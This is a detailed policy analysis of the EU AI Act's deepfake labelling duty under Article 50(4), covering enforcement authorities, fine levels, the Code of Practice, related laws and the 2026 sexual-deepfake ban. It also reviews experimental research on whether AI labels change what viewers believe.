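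Critics had rejected the complexity argument before either company signed. When Indicator published its first audit in October 2025, Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, asked companies to identify specific technical obstacles rather than use complexity "as a shield for inaction". After the second audit, Brendan Quinn, who runs the IPTC, said that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on AI transparency, said the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

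Quinn's claim is a little too strong. Indicator found that the result depended on the tool that made the file, the device that uploaded it and the platform that received it, and no single company controls all three. Harris's criticism also applies less well to the Code than to earlier promises, because supervisors will check whether signatories keep to it. But complexity can't explain why Google and Meta missed their own generators' output in 2025, or why Meta AI added no C2PA credentials in March 2026 although Meta sits on the coalition's steering committee.

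Better detection would help with the rest. Signatories of Section 1 must offer free detection tools and, by 2 February 2027, make them interoperable. In August 2026, Indicator looked for public detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of those six.

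## How is the duty enforced, and can it reach people who mean to deceive?

National authorities enforce the labelling duty against most deployers. They can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These fines give ordinary businesses a good reason to label their deepfakes, but are much less of a deterrent to people who hide their identity, as fraudsters usually do.

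### Who handles a case?

Every member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority to supervise AI systems. This arrangement comes from EU product law, under which similar authorities check toys and electrical goods. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can monitor remotely, look at providers' documents and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) adds that they can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system, generally within 15 working days.

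Some of these powers are better suited to faulty products than to missing labels. If a travel agency posts an unlabelled deepfake made with a lawful image generator, nothing is wrong with the generator, so it makes more sense for the regulator to order the agency to label the picture or take it down.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises a small group of deployers. In a footnote to paragraph 151 of the Guidelines, the Commission says that the AI Office can enforce Article 50(4) only where one company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, and also deploys the system. (A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots.) For example, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI if it used its own image generator to make a deepfake for an advertisement, but the French authorities would supervise a bakery in Lyon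 that used the same generator.

The AI Office is responsible in more cases than the footnote describes. Under Article 75(1), which the European Parliament and Council amended in July, it is also responsible where different companies in the same group provide the model, provide the system and deploy it. The Office is also responsible for AI systems built into a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. National authorities still supervise deployers outside the provider's group, including the bakery if it uses a generator built into Instagram.

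A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the AI Office can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. An election campaign targeted by a deepfake could be over by then. Once the AI Office acts, it can inspect premises, order a company to keep documents, and accept the company's binding promises instead of finding against it. If a company ignores an order, the AI Office can add a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

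The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. One of them, the European Court of Auditors, has signed the deployers' section of the Code.

### Which countries are ready?

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, a year before the labelling duty began, and many missed the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found on 17 June 2026 that nine of the 27 had designated all the authorities they needed. Twelve had done part of the work, often only by drafting a law, and six had designated none. The examples below, from six countries, show how much progress varied.

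| Country | Main authorities | Position in mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | Designated in 2025 |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Designated by a law in force since October 2025 |
| Spain | Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency, with sectoral bodies | Agency designated, but further legislation still in draft |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) | Cabinet had adopted a bill that parliament still had to pass |
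| France | Directorate-General for Competition, Consumer Affairs and Fraud Control, coordinating other bodies | Proposed in draft legislation |
| Netherlands | Ten sectoral bodies, with the data protection and digital infrastructure authorities coordinating | Proposed in a draft law of April 2026 |

The four countries with unfinished legislation may have made progress since June. *Single Point of Contact*, a web page from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, describes the office through which the Commission and other countries' authorities contact Germany, but that role alone does not give the office the power to fine anyone.

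Ireland has moved furthest since June. The president has signed the law that sets up a national AI office (President of Ireland, *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*). The office's chairwoman and board were in place by 5 August, three days after the duty began (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026). The office coordinates the 15 bodies but does not replace them (William Fry, a law firm, *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, 2026). An editorial in The Irish Times (2026) described this model as "spreading the burden widely". Regulators can supervise industries they already know, but someone who sees a fake doctor selling vitamins may not know whether to write to a health, consumer or communications regulator.

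The law firm CMS warns in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that so many authorities could apply the Act differently. CMS is mainly concerned with obligations other than Article 50, but differences would matter for deepfakes too, because one posted online can reach every member state at once.

Designating an authority does not always give it the powers it needs. Article 99 sets the maximum fines but leaves each member state to write its own rules on penalties and procedure. In Italy, the law that designated the cybersecurity agency left the details of its inspection and sanctioning powers to later government decrees. If a member state fails to meet its obligations, the Commission can take it to court.

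These delays should give deployers little comfort. Article 50(4) binds a German company whether or not a German authority can fine it yet. If the company leaves an unlabelled video online until the authority gets its powers, people will still be seeing it for the first time, and the authority will have an easy case.

### Complaints, and the cases so far

Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that a deployer has broken the Act complain to the relevant authority. The complainant need not have suffered any harm, so a viewer, a consumer group or a competitor can report an unlabelled deepfake, as can the person it depicts. A useful complaint would include a link, a dated screenshot or recording, and some reason to think that AI made the content.

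The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Under data protection law, by contrast, people can go to court if the authority ignores their complaint for three months. The AI Act also gives viewers no right to compensation. However, Article 110 adds the Act to the laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions, in which an approved organisation sues on behalf of many consumers.

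As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a complaint, investigation or fine under Article 50(4). This is weak evidence of how many deployers comply, because the duty is four months old, several authorities were still waiting for their powers in the summer, and authorities have no general reason to announce complaints. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding promises and name the companies, but it oversees few deployers of deepfakes. National authorities' annual reports to the Commission may give the first reliable count.

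### How large can a fine be?

The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. These are, broadly, firms with fewer than 250 employees and a turnover of no more than €50 million, so the percentage of turnover is always the lower figure for them. A design studio with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000.

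| Deployer | Turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| Large company | €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| Large company | €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| Small mid-cap | €120 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million |
| Small firm | €4 million | €120,000 | €120,000 |

The "small mid-caps" in the table are companies that have outgrown the category of small and medium-sized enterprises but have fewer than 750 employees and, broadly, a turnover of up to €150 million. In paragraph 152 of the Guidelines, the Commission mentions the lower maximum only for small and medium-sized enterprises, but the Omnibus extended it to small mid-caps in a new Article 99(6a), and the Act prevails over the Guidelines. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million faces a maximum fine of €4.5 million, which more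 than triples to €15 million if the company grows out of the category.

These are the maximum fines, and most should be far lower. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and whether the deployer cooperated. National rules may also provide for warnings, which seem more suitable for a museum that forgets one label. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. For EU institutions, the maximum is €750,000.

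The maximum fine for the smallest deployers is very low. A student who earns €20 a month from deepfake videos has to label them, but the most they could be fined is 3% of €240 a year, or €7.20. Taken literally, the rule would set the maximum at zero for a company founded this spring, because it had no turnover in the previous financial year. A court might well reject that result, since the Act also requires penalties to be effective and dissuasive. The rule is meant to protect small honest businesses, but it also limits the fine for a shell company that someone sets up to run a scam.

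### What does signing the Code change?

The Commission approved the Code in an opinion on 8 July 2026, making it a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. The AI Board agreed the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). A signatory that has carried out the Code's measures can therefore easily answer most of an authority's questions.

Signing the Code can also reduce a fine. In paragraph 149 of the Guidelines, the Commission says that authorities may treat commitments implemented under the Code as a mitigating factor, so a company that signed the Code and then ignored it cannot rely on its signature. A signature also does not excuse a missing label. Whether the deployer has committed a breach still depends on the Act, and the signatory's own promises may make it harder to argue that it did not know what to do.

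According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a company may sign only the section for providers or only the one for deployers, but it must accept every commitment in the section it signs. A senior executive has to sign, and the company can later withdraw by letter, but it then loses the benefits of signing.

Declining to sign the Code does not breach the Act. However, non-signatories should be ready to document how their labels meet the Act, including through a comparison with the Code that the Commission calls a "gap analysis". They may also get more requests for information.

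Suppose a regional broadcaster has not signed the Code and labels its deepfakes "This scene is artificial" instead of "AI". In its analysis, it could note that the sentence is at least as clear as the acronym, then record how long the label stays on screen, how viewers who tune in late are informed, and who checks the label before broadcast. A few pages would probably be enough, and a small studio that makes two deepfakes a year may find writing them easier than adopting the whole Code.

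The broadcaster should also keep proof of the date of any deepfake it made before 2 August 2026. The Commission's page on signing the Code describes the exemption for older deepfakes as covering content "generated and already made available" before that date, but the Guidelines, which are more authoritative, do not require the content to have been published by then.

### Will deceivers simply leave off the label?

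People who use deepfakes to steal money or win votes dishonestly want viewers to think the deepfakes are real, so they have a strong reason not to label them. The duty therefore seems to affect mainly the people who were least likely to deceive anyone, which is a weakness if it is meant to reduce deception.

The duty applies to many people who mean to deceive, but it does little against those already willing to commit fraud. A fraudster who regularly makes money from fake videos is acting professionally in the Commission's sense, and so is a propagandist paid by a government. Fraudsters outside the EU are also covered if they target people in the EU. An unpaid activist who posts a political deepfake in a personal capacity probably is not covered, because of the personal-use exclusion.

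Defenders of the Act can point out that the provider of the AI system has to add a machine-readable mark, so a fraudster who uses an ordinary commercial generator automatically produces a marked file. A platform, journalist or bank could then detect the mark even though the fraudster disclosed nothing. The marking requirement has applied to older generators as well as new ones since 2 December 2026.

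The mark is only useful if it survives and someone can read it. William Fry notes that the Guidelines require providers to make detection available, and let them rely on their own or third-party tools only until common standards emerge, which has not yet happened. Shortly before the duty began, Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported that experts had warned that technical gaps and the lack of common standards could undermine enforcement. The September upload tests support these warnings, since platforms missed files whose marks the researchers could read with free tools, and then stripped most of the marks.

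A determined fraudster can also remove a mark. Taking a screenshot removes ordinary metadata. Watermarks in the picture itself are harder to remove, but the Act requires them to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Someone who runs an open-source model on their own computer may be able to switch off the code that adds the mark. Marks therefore help most against careless deceivers, and the absence of a mark does not show that a video is genuine. An investigator can use a surviving mark to identify the tool that made the file, but not necessarily the person who posted it.

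The duty makes some deceivers easier to penalise because a breach is easier to prove than fraud. To prove fraud, a prosecutor normally has to show that someone intended to deceive and that a victim lost money or might have. Under Article 50(4), the authority only has to show that a deployer used AI professionally to make a deepfake and did not label it properly.

This could matter a great deal for businesses that stay just within other laws. Suppose a public relations agency, paid by a property developer, posts 30 videos of realistic AI-generated "residents" who oppose a new wind farm. Each says only that the turbines would spoil the view, which is an opinion and so hard to call false. The residents don't exist, so nobody can complain that their face was used. Article 50(4) may be the most direct rule the agency has broken. The agency could argue that invented people are not "existing" persons,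 but the Commission rejects that reading, and the videos may also show the real landscape, which is an existing place.

The authority still has to prove that AI made the videos. The agency might claim that it hired actors, and detection software makes mistakes. But the authority can ask for contracts, invoices and original recordings, which an agency with real actors should have. A surviving machine-readable mark would also be valuable evidence, so the provider's duty to mark AI output helps to enforce the deployer's duty to label deepfakes.

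All this assumes the authority knows whom to ask. EU market surveillance law lets authorities require businesses to provide information about who owns a website, but lawmakers had in mind sellers of unsafe products, who usually want customers to find them. If someone posts through a stolen account, from outside the EU and under a false name, the authority may have nobody to question. It can send such a person an order, but it has no realistic way to collect a fine.

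### What can other laws forbid, even with a label?

Labelling a deepfake as artificial does not give the deployer permission to use someone's face, music or money. In paragraphs 126 to 129 of the Guidelines, the Commission lists several other laws that continue to apply, and the authorities that enforce them keep their own powers.

| Area of law | What a deployer may still have to do |
|---|---|
| Data protection | Have a legal basis for using a living person's data, and inform that person |
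| Personality rights | Get permission to use a face or voice, where national law requires it |
| Copyright and trademarks | Get permission to use protected footage, music or logos |
| Consumer law | Avoid misleading claims and omissions |
| Political advertising | Identify the advertisement as political and disclose who paid for it |
| Criminal law | Avoid fraud, blackmail and illegal sexual material |

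Data protection law is often the strongest tool for people whom a deepfake depicts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if a living person is identifiable, and the deployer then needs a legal basis such as consent or a contract. A film company that has hired an actor usually has one, but the deployer of an unauthorised celebrity endorsement almost certainly doesn't. The maximum fine for the most serious GDPR breaches, €20 million or 4% of turnover, is also higher than the maximum for a missing label. The GDPR doesn't cover the agency's invented residents, because they aren't real people.

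Reed Smith points out that a missing label in advertising, particularly influencer marketing, may be a misleading omission under consumer law. If the omission was likely to affect what people bought, a consumer authority and a market surveillance authority could both take action against the company over the same video.

Political advertisements have had their own EU rules since October 2025. Regulation 2024/900 requires each one to state that it is political, who paid for it, and other details such as the election it concerns. A party that shows a deepfake of its opponent in an advertisement must therefore disclose both that the video was made or altered with AI and who paid for the advertisement. Personal opinions that people post without payment generally fall outside these rules as well.

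Some countries go further and give people a remedy specifically against deepfakes. Italy's 2025 AI law added a criminal offence, punishable by one to five years in prison, for causing unjust harm to a person by spreading, without consent, AI-altered images, videos or voices that can pass as genuine. The offence applies to private individuals, so it can cover someone whom Article 50(4) exempts. A prominent label might help the defence, though, because the offence requires that the content be capable of misleading people about whether it is genuine.

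In 2025 the Danish government proposed amending the Copyright Act so that people could object when others share realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or body without permission, with exceptions for satire and parody. Because the test is consent, the proposal would protect people even if nobody is deceived. Under such a rule, a clone of a teacher's voice shared without permission could be unlawful in Denmark even if it is labelled as Article 50(4) requires.

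Unlike Article 50(4), the Danish proposal and the Italian offence are meant to protect the person depicted. It may matter very little to that person that strangers know the video is fake.

### What did the AI Act ban on 2 December 2026?

The AI Act prohibits only sexual deepfakes outright. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

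The bans apply differently to companies that provide AI tools (providers) and those that use them (deployers). A provider violates the bans if it designs a tool to produce the prohibited material. It also violates them if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without major technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. A general image generator is therefore lawful if its safeguards work reasonably well, even if someone occasionally gets around them. A deployer violates the bans only if it uses a system to make the prohibited material on purpose, not if the system produces it by accident.

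The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, or pictures in which a person appears partly undressed but no intimate parts are visible. Nor does it cover changes to an existing intimate picture that expose nothing more, such as a new background. According to Jarovsky, the maximum fine for breaching either ban is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is again the lower of the two, but this does not apply to small mid-caps.

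A teenager who uses a "nudify" app on a classmate's photograph probably does not breach the ban, because people who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers, but the app's provider does. Targeting providers is sensible, since one may have thousands of users, but the classmate will also need criminal law. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, producing and publicly sharing sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm.

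None of this covers a fake politician or a fake investment adviser. An older ban, in force since February 2025, may sometimes help. It prohibits AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A system built to clone relatives' voices for telephone scams could fall under it. But an authority would have to prove the distortion and the harm, whereas it can see that a label is missing by watching the video.

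### One fake minister, three posters

Suppose an unlabelled deepfake video appears on a social network in November 2026. It shows a finance minister recommending an investment website that steals people's deposits. Whether the law can be enforced depends largely on who made the video.

If a registered company in Vienna made the deepfake, almost every law in this area applies. The minister can complain under the GDPR, investors can go to the police, and anyone can report the missing label. The labelling case is the easiest to prove but probably the least important. A company with a turnover of €1 million faces a maximum fine of €30,000, which it could treat as a business expense. A fraud conviction is a much greater threat. The missing label might still help investigators early on, before they have found any victims.

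If a criminal group outside the EU makes a deepfake video and posts it through a stolen advertising account, the duty still applies but nobody can enforce it. The police might trace the payments, and the platform can remove the video and block the account. A machine-readable mark could help the platform find copies, unless the group removed the mark. Such a group would be unlikely to label the video even if the fine were higher.

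If an unpaid activist made the video to embarrass the minister and thought the investment website was a harmless joke, Article 50(4) probably does not apply. Viewers may still lose as much money as in the other two cases. The minister could rely on the GDPR or national personality rights, but the first practical step, whoever made the video, would be to report it to the platform.

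## Do labels change what people believe?

A lawfully labelled deepfake can still mislead people. For the label to help, viewers have to notice it, understand it and give the content less weight, without concluding that everything unlabelled is genuine. Researchers have tested each of these steps, but seldom together and seldom with a label like the EU's. Their experiments suggest that labels reduce but don't eliminate belief in deepfakes, and also make people doubt some true claims.

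Many of the studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. A common rule of thumb is that 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD is a medium one.

### Do people notice labels?

Most experiments on belief make the label almost impossible to miss, so they reveal little about whether people notice labels. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) showed people a written warning for at least five seconds before a deepfake video began. They accept that real labels are often subtler and may go unnoticed, which would make them less effective.

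Interviews and group discussions suggest that people can miss labels. *Signals of Provenance* (2025), a study of sighted and blind users, describes a participant who became so absorbed in a short video that they noticed the on-screen information only after it ended. For *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues held five group discussions with 18 people from the EU and the US. Many participants had not noticed AI labels, even on platforms that already used them.

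Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, tracked the eyes of 60 pupils at a Chinese high school and found that a simple label drew more attention to comments by AI bots. In another eye-tracking study, *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), a one-line AI notice on a news article made readers look longer, while a detailed notice did not. Neither result shows whether someone scrolling through a feed would look at a two-letter label in the corner of a video.

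A label that people notice may hold their attention rather than deter them from watching. *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement* tested a realistic AI-made clip of a reporter on young TikTok users. Those who saw an AI label were more inclined to keep watching, perhaps out of curiosity.

The most relevant evidence on whether people notice labels comes from the tests behind the EU icons, in which adding a word such as "modified" helped. Szczesna (2026), in *A label does not change behavior. The design of a label does*, writes that the icon alone made almost no difference to how people perceived the content, but the European Commission's published summary does not go that far. The summary also does not show whether anyone believed the content less.

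### Do people understand them?

In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 911 people to see social media posts with one of ten label designs or no label. Labels made people more likely to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, although their trust in the label varied with its design.

People can confuse where content came from with whether it is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research by Epstein and colleagues in which people correctly linked the words "AI generated" with AI, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. The EU's wording is therefore sensible for a duty that also covers deepfakes that aren't meant to mislead. Even neutral wording does not fully prevent the confusion. In several experiments, people treated "AI-generated" as a sign that the claim was false.

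Vague labels may also lead people to avoid content before they have properly considered its subject. *The paradox of AI content labeling* found this effect with ambiguous labels on short videos, but not with clear ones. The two letters that the Code requires are fairly ambiguous because they don't show whether AI generated a whole scene or only a voice. A few extra words, such as "voice generated with AI", would help.

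People do not always respond well to more detail. The 105 participants in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found detailed labels more transparent and engaged with the images as much as before, but the pupils in Chen and colleagues' study engaged less when the disclosure was detailed. That second result is weaker because each group had only about 20 pupils, though it is still a reason to keep any added detail brief.

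### How much influence does a labelled deepfake keep?

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports the most direct test. In the first two experiments, Americans watched a 60-second video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. In the third, people in the UK watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group in the first two experiments saw a version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the confession.

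The researchers then asked participants whether the person was guilty and why. The table shows the share who said yes and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Participants | Deepfake without warning | Deepfake with warning | Confession drowned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, 2022 | 175 | Not tested | 53% | 12% |
| Bribe, 2023 | 275 | 86% | 47% | 10% |
| Eating meat, 2024 | 223 | 88% | 56% | Not tested |

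In the 2023 experiment, the warning reduced the video's effect on average guilt ratings by a little over 60%. On a scale from −3 to +3, the ratings were 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one and −0.29 in the control group. But about half of the people who read the warning still relied on the fake confession.

Disbelief in the warning only partly explains why deepfakes still influence people who have been warned. Among people who had read a warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake, between 45% and 54% still used it as evidence of guilt. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. One explanation is that people want a complete account of what happened, and keep using discredited information when they have nothing to replace it.

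Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another explanation. John Carter was invented for the experiment and participants knew almost nothing else about him, so some may have treated the confession as part of the story they had to judge, much as filmgoers form opinions about characters they know are fictional. Viewers of a real deepfake usually know more about the person and can look for other reports.

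Spearing and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by giving participants more information. In two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK, participants read several statements about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a local politician. A warning lowered the politician's guilt ratings in both experiments, but they stayed well above those of people who never saw the video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. The warning and this information together removed only about half of the video's effect. There was no other suspect, so participants still had no alternative explanation of who was responsible.

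In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, most people who saw a warning and recognised the deepfake explained their judgement by pointing to something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw. At most 43% mentioned the warning. As deepfakes lose their visible flaws, viewers will have to rely more on the label, but many of these participants did not seem to trust a warning by itself.

#### Images on social media

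Labels on images have smaller effects. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans real social media posts with AI-made images that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. After an unrelated task to distract them, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (SD) and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 SD. In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 SD.

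In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found a larger effect for the neutral wording. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had really happened. The label "AI-generated" lowered the perceived authenticity of the labelled images by 0.27 SD, and "misleading" lowered it by 0.28 SD. The wording may matter less in German, or people may have become warier of AI since the American experiments of 2023.

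Wittenberg and colleagues' results suggest that adding words such as "this never happened" to the EU icon would reduce belief more than the icon alone.

#### Reputations and arguments

Someone can accept that a video is fake and still think less of the person in it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which fact-checks did not repair the damage deepfakes had done to politicians' reputations. A label on a fake speech may therefore correct what viewers believe the politician said without restoring their opinion of the politician.

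Labels seem to have even less effect on how persuasive arguments are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

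This is less of a failure than it seems, because a good argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. Learning that AI wrote it gives readers no strong reason to reject it. A deepfake, however, serves as evidence, and a recorded confession matters only if the person really made it. The experiment is therefore relevant mainly to the companion duty for AI-written text.

### Do labels make people doubt true claims?

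The transport operator's clip used the mayor's cloned voice to announce a real closure of tram line 4. Passengers should learn from the label that the mayor did not record the announcement, but they should still plan another route. A label that makes them doubt the closure is misleading.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed their survey to separate this effect from lower belief in falsehoods. They asked 1,354 people, half from the EU and half from the US, to judge whether news posts were true. Both true and false posts appeared with AI-made and human-made images. A control group saw no labels. The others saw "AI-Generated" in the top right corner of AI-made images, but for some of them the researchers deliberately got a few labels wrong.

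| Image | Claim | What labels did to correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | Raised them slightly |
| AI-made | True | Lowered them |
| Human-made | False | Lowered them |
| Human-made | True | No significant change |

In the first row, participants recognised 84.9% of false claims with AI-made images when the image had a label, and 82.1% when it did not. The losses in the next two rows outweighed this small gain, so people who saw labels were very slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. That overall difference was only just statistically significant. The pattern across the rows is more reliable, and suggests that participants took the label as a sign that the claim was false instead of examining the claim.

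Other studies found the same loss of trust in true content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI-made images lowered belief in political news posts even when the claims were true. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite Altay and Gilardi, who found that people trusted accurate headlines less when a label attributed them to AI, partly because readers assumed AI had written the whole story.

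In a study of 433 people rating Chinese social media posts about food safety and disease, labels lowered trust in true posts and raised it in false ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey found no such reversal with images, so the effect may be specific to the subject, the audience or the use of text.

Some of this doubt is reasonable. News organisations usually have photographs of real events, so an AI-made picture of an explosion is weak evidence that no explosion occurred. This reasoning doesn't apply to the tram announcement, because a busy mayor may have an ordinary reason to use a cloned voice.

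An explanation might limit the damage. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-made news images when the publisher said it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it gave only a simple disclaimer. The publisher still lost some trust compared with using photographs. The transport operator could try "Mayor's voice generated with AI, text approved by the mayor", but the research on privacy explanations does not show whether this wording would work.

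#### Wrong labels and general warnings

Wrongly labelling a real video as a deepfake also reduces belief in it. In their 2023 experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants that a genuine recording of the bribe confession was a deepfake. The share who considered the official guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. A politician caught on camera could similarly benefit by persuading people that the video is fake.

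General warnings are a poor substitute for a label on a particular video. When Clark and Lewandowsky only reminded people that deepfakes exist, participants became no better at recognising the fake and also gave less weight to the genuine confession. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told participants that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% correctly identified the single fake, and nearly half selected more than one video.

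These results support the EU's rule that each ordinary deepfake needs its own label, but they offer less support for the lighter rule for creative works. If a drama-documentary opens with a notice that AI made "some scenes", viewers get much the same information as they would from a general warning, so some may start doubting the genuine archive footage.

### Does a missing label make a fake look genuine?

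If people get used to seeing labels on AI-made content, they may assume that anything without one is real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect, or false authenticity when the unlabelled content is fake. Pennycook and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect with fact-checks, where warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe those without warnings.

To test whether labelling some images makes unlabelled ones seem more authentic, Pawelczyk and colleagues showed some participants six AI-made images with labels on only three. These participants rated the unlabelled images 0.057 SD more authentic than people who saw no labels, a difference about a fifth the size of the label's direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

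The increase that Pawelczyk and colleagues measured is partly a benefit, because most of it seems to have come from genuine photographs, which people were right to trust more. The rise for unlabelled AI-made images was smaller and not statistically significant, though the study had too few participants to establish whether there was a real effect.

Labels might do more harm than good if too few deepfakes carry them. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered the perceived authenticity of an AI-made image by 0.091, and seeing labels raised that of unlabelled images by 0.019. By a rough calculation, if these figures held everywhere, labels would reduce total belief in deepfakes only if more than about 17% of the deepfakes people see carried one. Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on a third of the deepfakes in their sample, but Science Feedback found them on only 16.5% of AI-made misinformation.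 The threshold would be about 11% with the smaller increase found for unlabelled AI-made images, and it probably changes with the number of labels people see.

The calculation also leaves out misleading posts with genuine pictures, such as an old photograph of a riot presented as new. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images when other posts had AI labels. No AI labelling rule could fix this, because the photographs are real.

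Explaining the labels to users may not help much. Höltervennhoff and colleagues want platforms to teach users that an AI label indicates where content came from, not that it is false. But *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that in research on fact-checks, the effect persisted even after participants learned how the labelling policy worked.

People do not trust the labelling system blindly. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 67% of the participants whose labels were all correct wrongly thought they had seen AI-made images without one. The labels still influenced their judgements.

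### Do people stop noticing labels?

Advertisers, Google and Meta have warned that people could pay less attention to labels if there are too many. This is plausible, since few people still read cookie notices, but there is little evidence for it.

The research group AlgoSoc cites a study by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch to argue that too much information can lead people to ignore warnings. The study examined privacy policies and terms of service, which take far longer to read than a two-letter icon, so it is better evidence against long labels than against frequent ones.

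Szczesna mentions an unnamed 2026 study in which the effect of AI labels on sharing had dropped significantly after 18 days. Even if the figure is right, it does not show whether people stopped noticing the labels or still noticed them but cared less.

The large experiments on images cannot show how labels affect people who see them regularly over a long period. Participants typically spent about ten minutes on Pawelczyk and colleagues' survey and saw three labels, whereas a regular Instagram user may see hundreds over several months. A proper test would show some people feeds with few labels and others feeds with many for weeks, then check whether they remembered which posts were labelled and whether they still believed those posts less.

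The proportion of labelled posts may matter more than the number. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues used identical Airbnb profiles but presented some as AI-written. People trusted those profiles less, but only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written ones. If nearly every post in a feed had an AI label, the label might stop affecting trust, even among people who still noticed it.

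This supports keeping labels off trivial edits. If people become used to honest uses of AI, labels may do less damage to their trust in true claims.

### Which findings apply to the EU's duty?

None of the main experiments tested the EU icon on a deepfake video in a real feed, so each differs in an important way from labelling under the duty.

| Study | Participants | What they saw | Main differences from the EU's duty |
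|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Lewandowsky | 673 in the US and UK | Fake confessions on video | Full-sentence warning before the video |
| Spearing and colleagues | 2,500 in the UK | Fake accusation on video | Warning that the content is probably false |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | 7,579 in the US | Misleading AI-made images | No true claims, no EU participants |
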